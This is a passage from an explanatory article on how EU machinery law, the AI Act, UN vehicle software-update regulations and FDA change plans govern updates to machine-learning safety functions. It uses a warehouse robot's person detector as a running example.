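These duties do not apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under other EU safety laws, as The National Law Review reported that month. Systems on the market before the relevant date are covered only if their design later changes significantly. That spares companies from redoing old paperwork but gives them a reason not to update old models.

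### Machines that change their own safety functions

EU machinery law will apply earlier, from 20 January 2027, and it covers the warehouse robot directly. It requires a third party to assess self-evolving safety components. The manufacturer of an ordinary protective device, such as the light curtain, may assess it without a third party if harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements. The makers of a locked detector may also have that choice, depending on what "self-evolving" means, which is not yet settled.

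The regulation also requires the manufacturer of a self-evolving machine to assess foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution and to set limits for its safety functions. Neither the machine's learning nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement and remain correctable at all times. It must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year and a record of new safety software for five years.

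These rules would prohibit a detector that retrained itself every night without limits. They would allow one that adapted to the brightness of an aisle, if its manufacturer could show that no permitted adjustment made it miss more people. That would be hard to show for a neural network, because the methods for proving that an update is harmless protect the model's results on particular test images, while the regulation covers hazards in the aisle.

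The machinery law defines substantial modification differently from the AI Act. The change may be physical or digital, but the manufacturer must not have foreseen or planned it, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require certain further protection, such as new guards that can't be added without changing the existing safety controls. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the warehouse's own technicians retrained the detector and then had to add scanners and rewire the safety controls, the law could treat the warehouse as the manufacturer.

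Version 1.1 increases the risk to kneeling workers, but it would probably fall outside this definition because the original makers planned and made it. Under the certificate, they still need the notified body's approval for any modification that may affect conformity, which is a stricter duty for them than the rule on substantial modification.

### Approving the update process

Car makers update the software in vehicles that customers already own, sometimes several times a year. Under UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, an authority approves the way a manufacturer handles these updates. The EU has required compliance for all new cars since July 2024.

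The manufacturer first needs a certificate for its software update management system, the procedures it uses to prepare, check, record and deliver updates. The certificate is valid for at most three years. Under these procedures, the manufacturer must identify which vehicles an update is for and check whether it is compatible with them. The manufacturer must also determine whether the update affects any type-approved system, adds or alters functions compared with the approved vehicle, or affects anything else the vehicle needs to operate safely.

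The vehicle itself must protect updates against tampering, and if a wireless update fails, it must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state. An identification number links the approved functions, such as braking or steering, to their software. If an update changes that software in a way that affects the approval, the manufacturer must apply for an extension or a new approval, and change the number. The manufacturer can release other updates under its own procedures. The EUCC's fast route for security patches divides the work in a similar way.

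If the detector's makers had such a certificate, they would need a procedure for identifying that version 1.1 changes an approved safety function, and they would then go back to the authority. The procedure would catch this more reliably than an engineer's judgement about whether the change is large, because it is based on what the software does, and person detection is on the list. But it would not reveal that the update is worse at detecting kneeling workers unless the makers' tests already counted them separately. Waymo's school-bus recall shows the same limit, though it happened in a country that does not use this type-approval system. A new method of predicting traffic disrupted an older feature, and a procedure requiring engineers to consider effects on other functions would have helped only if they had thought of that feature.

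The UN's rules on automated driving add to this approach. Regulation 157, the first of them, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and requires manufacturers to follow Regulation 156 for updates. In January 2026, a UN working party approved drafts of broader rules for automated driving and sent them to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which was due to vote on them in June. The drafts require manufacturers to present a safety case, have their safety management systems audited, monitor their vehicles in service and report what they find. The monitoring requirement goes further than Regulation 156, which concerns updates and does not require anyone to monitor how the streets change.

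### Who judges the change?

Approving a process relies heavily on the manufacturer, as do the other approaches. A medical device maker runs the tests and decides whether a change fits its plan. A provider under the AI Act decides whether a modification is substantial. Even in aviation, the designer produces most of the evidence. In each case the company also wants to sell the update, and a mistake may go unnoticed until someone is hurt.

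Several rules and proposals make it harder for manufacturers to judge their own changes too leniently. The FDA's plans fix the pass mark before training, which makes it harder to adjust the standard to suit the results. The agency also recommends publishing a summary of each plan's changes and test methods. Regulation 156 lets the authority examine the manufacturer's records, and the British commission's proposed fines would discourage companies from making convenient decisions. None of these measures replaces an independent test. For a detector that stops a robot, the strongest arrangement would combine pass marks agreed in advance with test images that the makers have never seen.

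| Approach | What the regulator approves | What triggers reassessment | Who must watch the operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, as in aviation | One version | Any new version | The manufacturer and the authority, through the aircraft's in-service safety programme |
| PCCP | One version and a list of changes, with tests | A significant change outside the plan, a failed test, or usually a change to the plan | The manufacturer, with few settled rules on how |
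| Substantial modification, as in the AI Act | A system, including planned changes | An unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | The provider, with reports from the organisations that use the system |
| Update process, as in Regulation 156 | The manufacturer's procedures, alongside the vehicle | An update that affects an approved function; expiry after three years | Nobody under Regulation 156; the manufacturer under the draft rules on automated driving |

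Every trigger in the table concerns the product or the paperwork. If the warehouse moves its popular goods into dim aisles, the miss rate becomes ten times higher, but none of these triggers applies because nobody has released a new version, departed from a plan or modified the detector. Only the duty to watch the operating conditions covers such a change, and it is the least developed part of the rules. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports that in 2025 the FDA asked the public how manufacturers should detect drift and what should trigger a closer look. In its discussion paper, the agency acknowledged that most evaluation still relies on old data or fixed benchmarks, which do not predict how a device will perform as conditions change.

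The manufacturer would also struggle to do this monitoring alone, because the customer controls the aisles. The British commission suggests that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers set out which risk controls each side will maintain. A warehouse contract could similarly require the manager to report any change in where people work, and the manufacturer to recalculate the miss rate before the robots return to those aisles.
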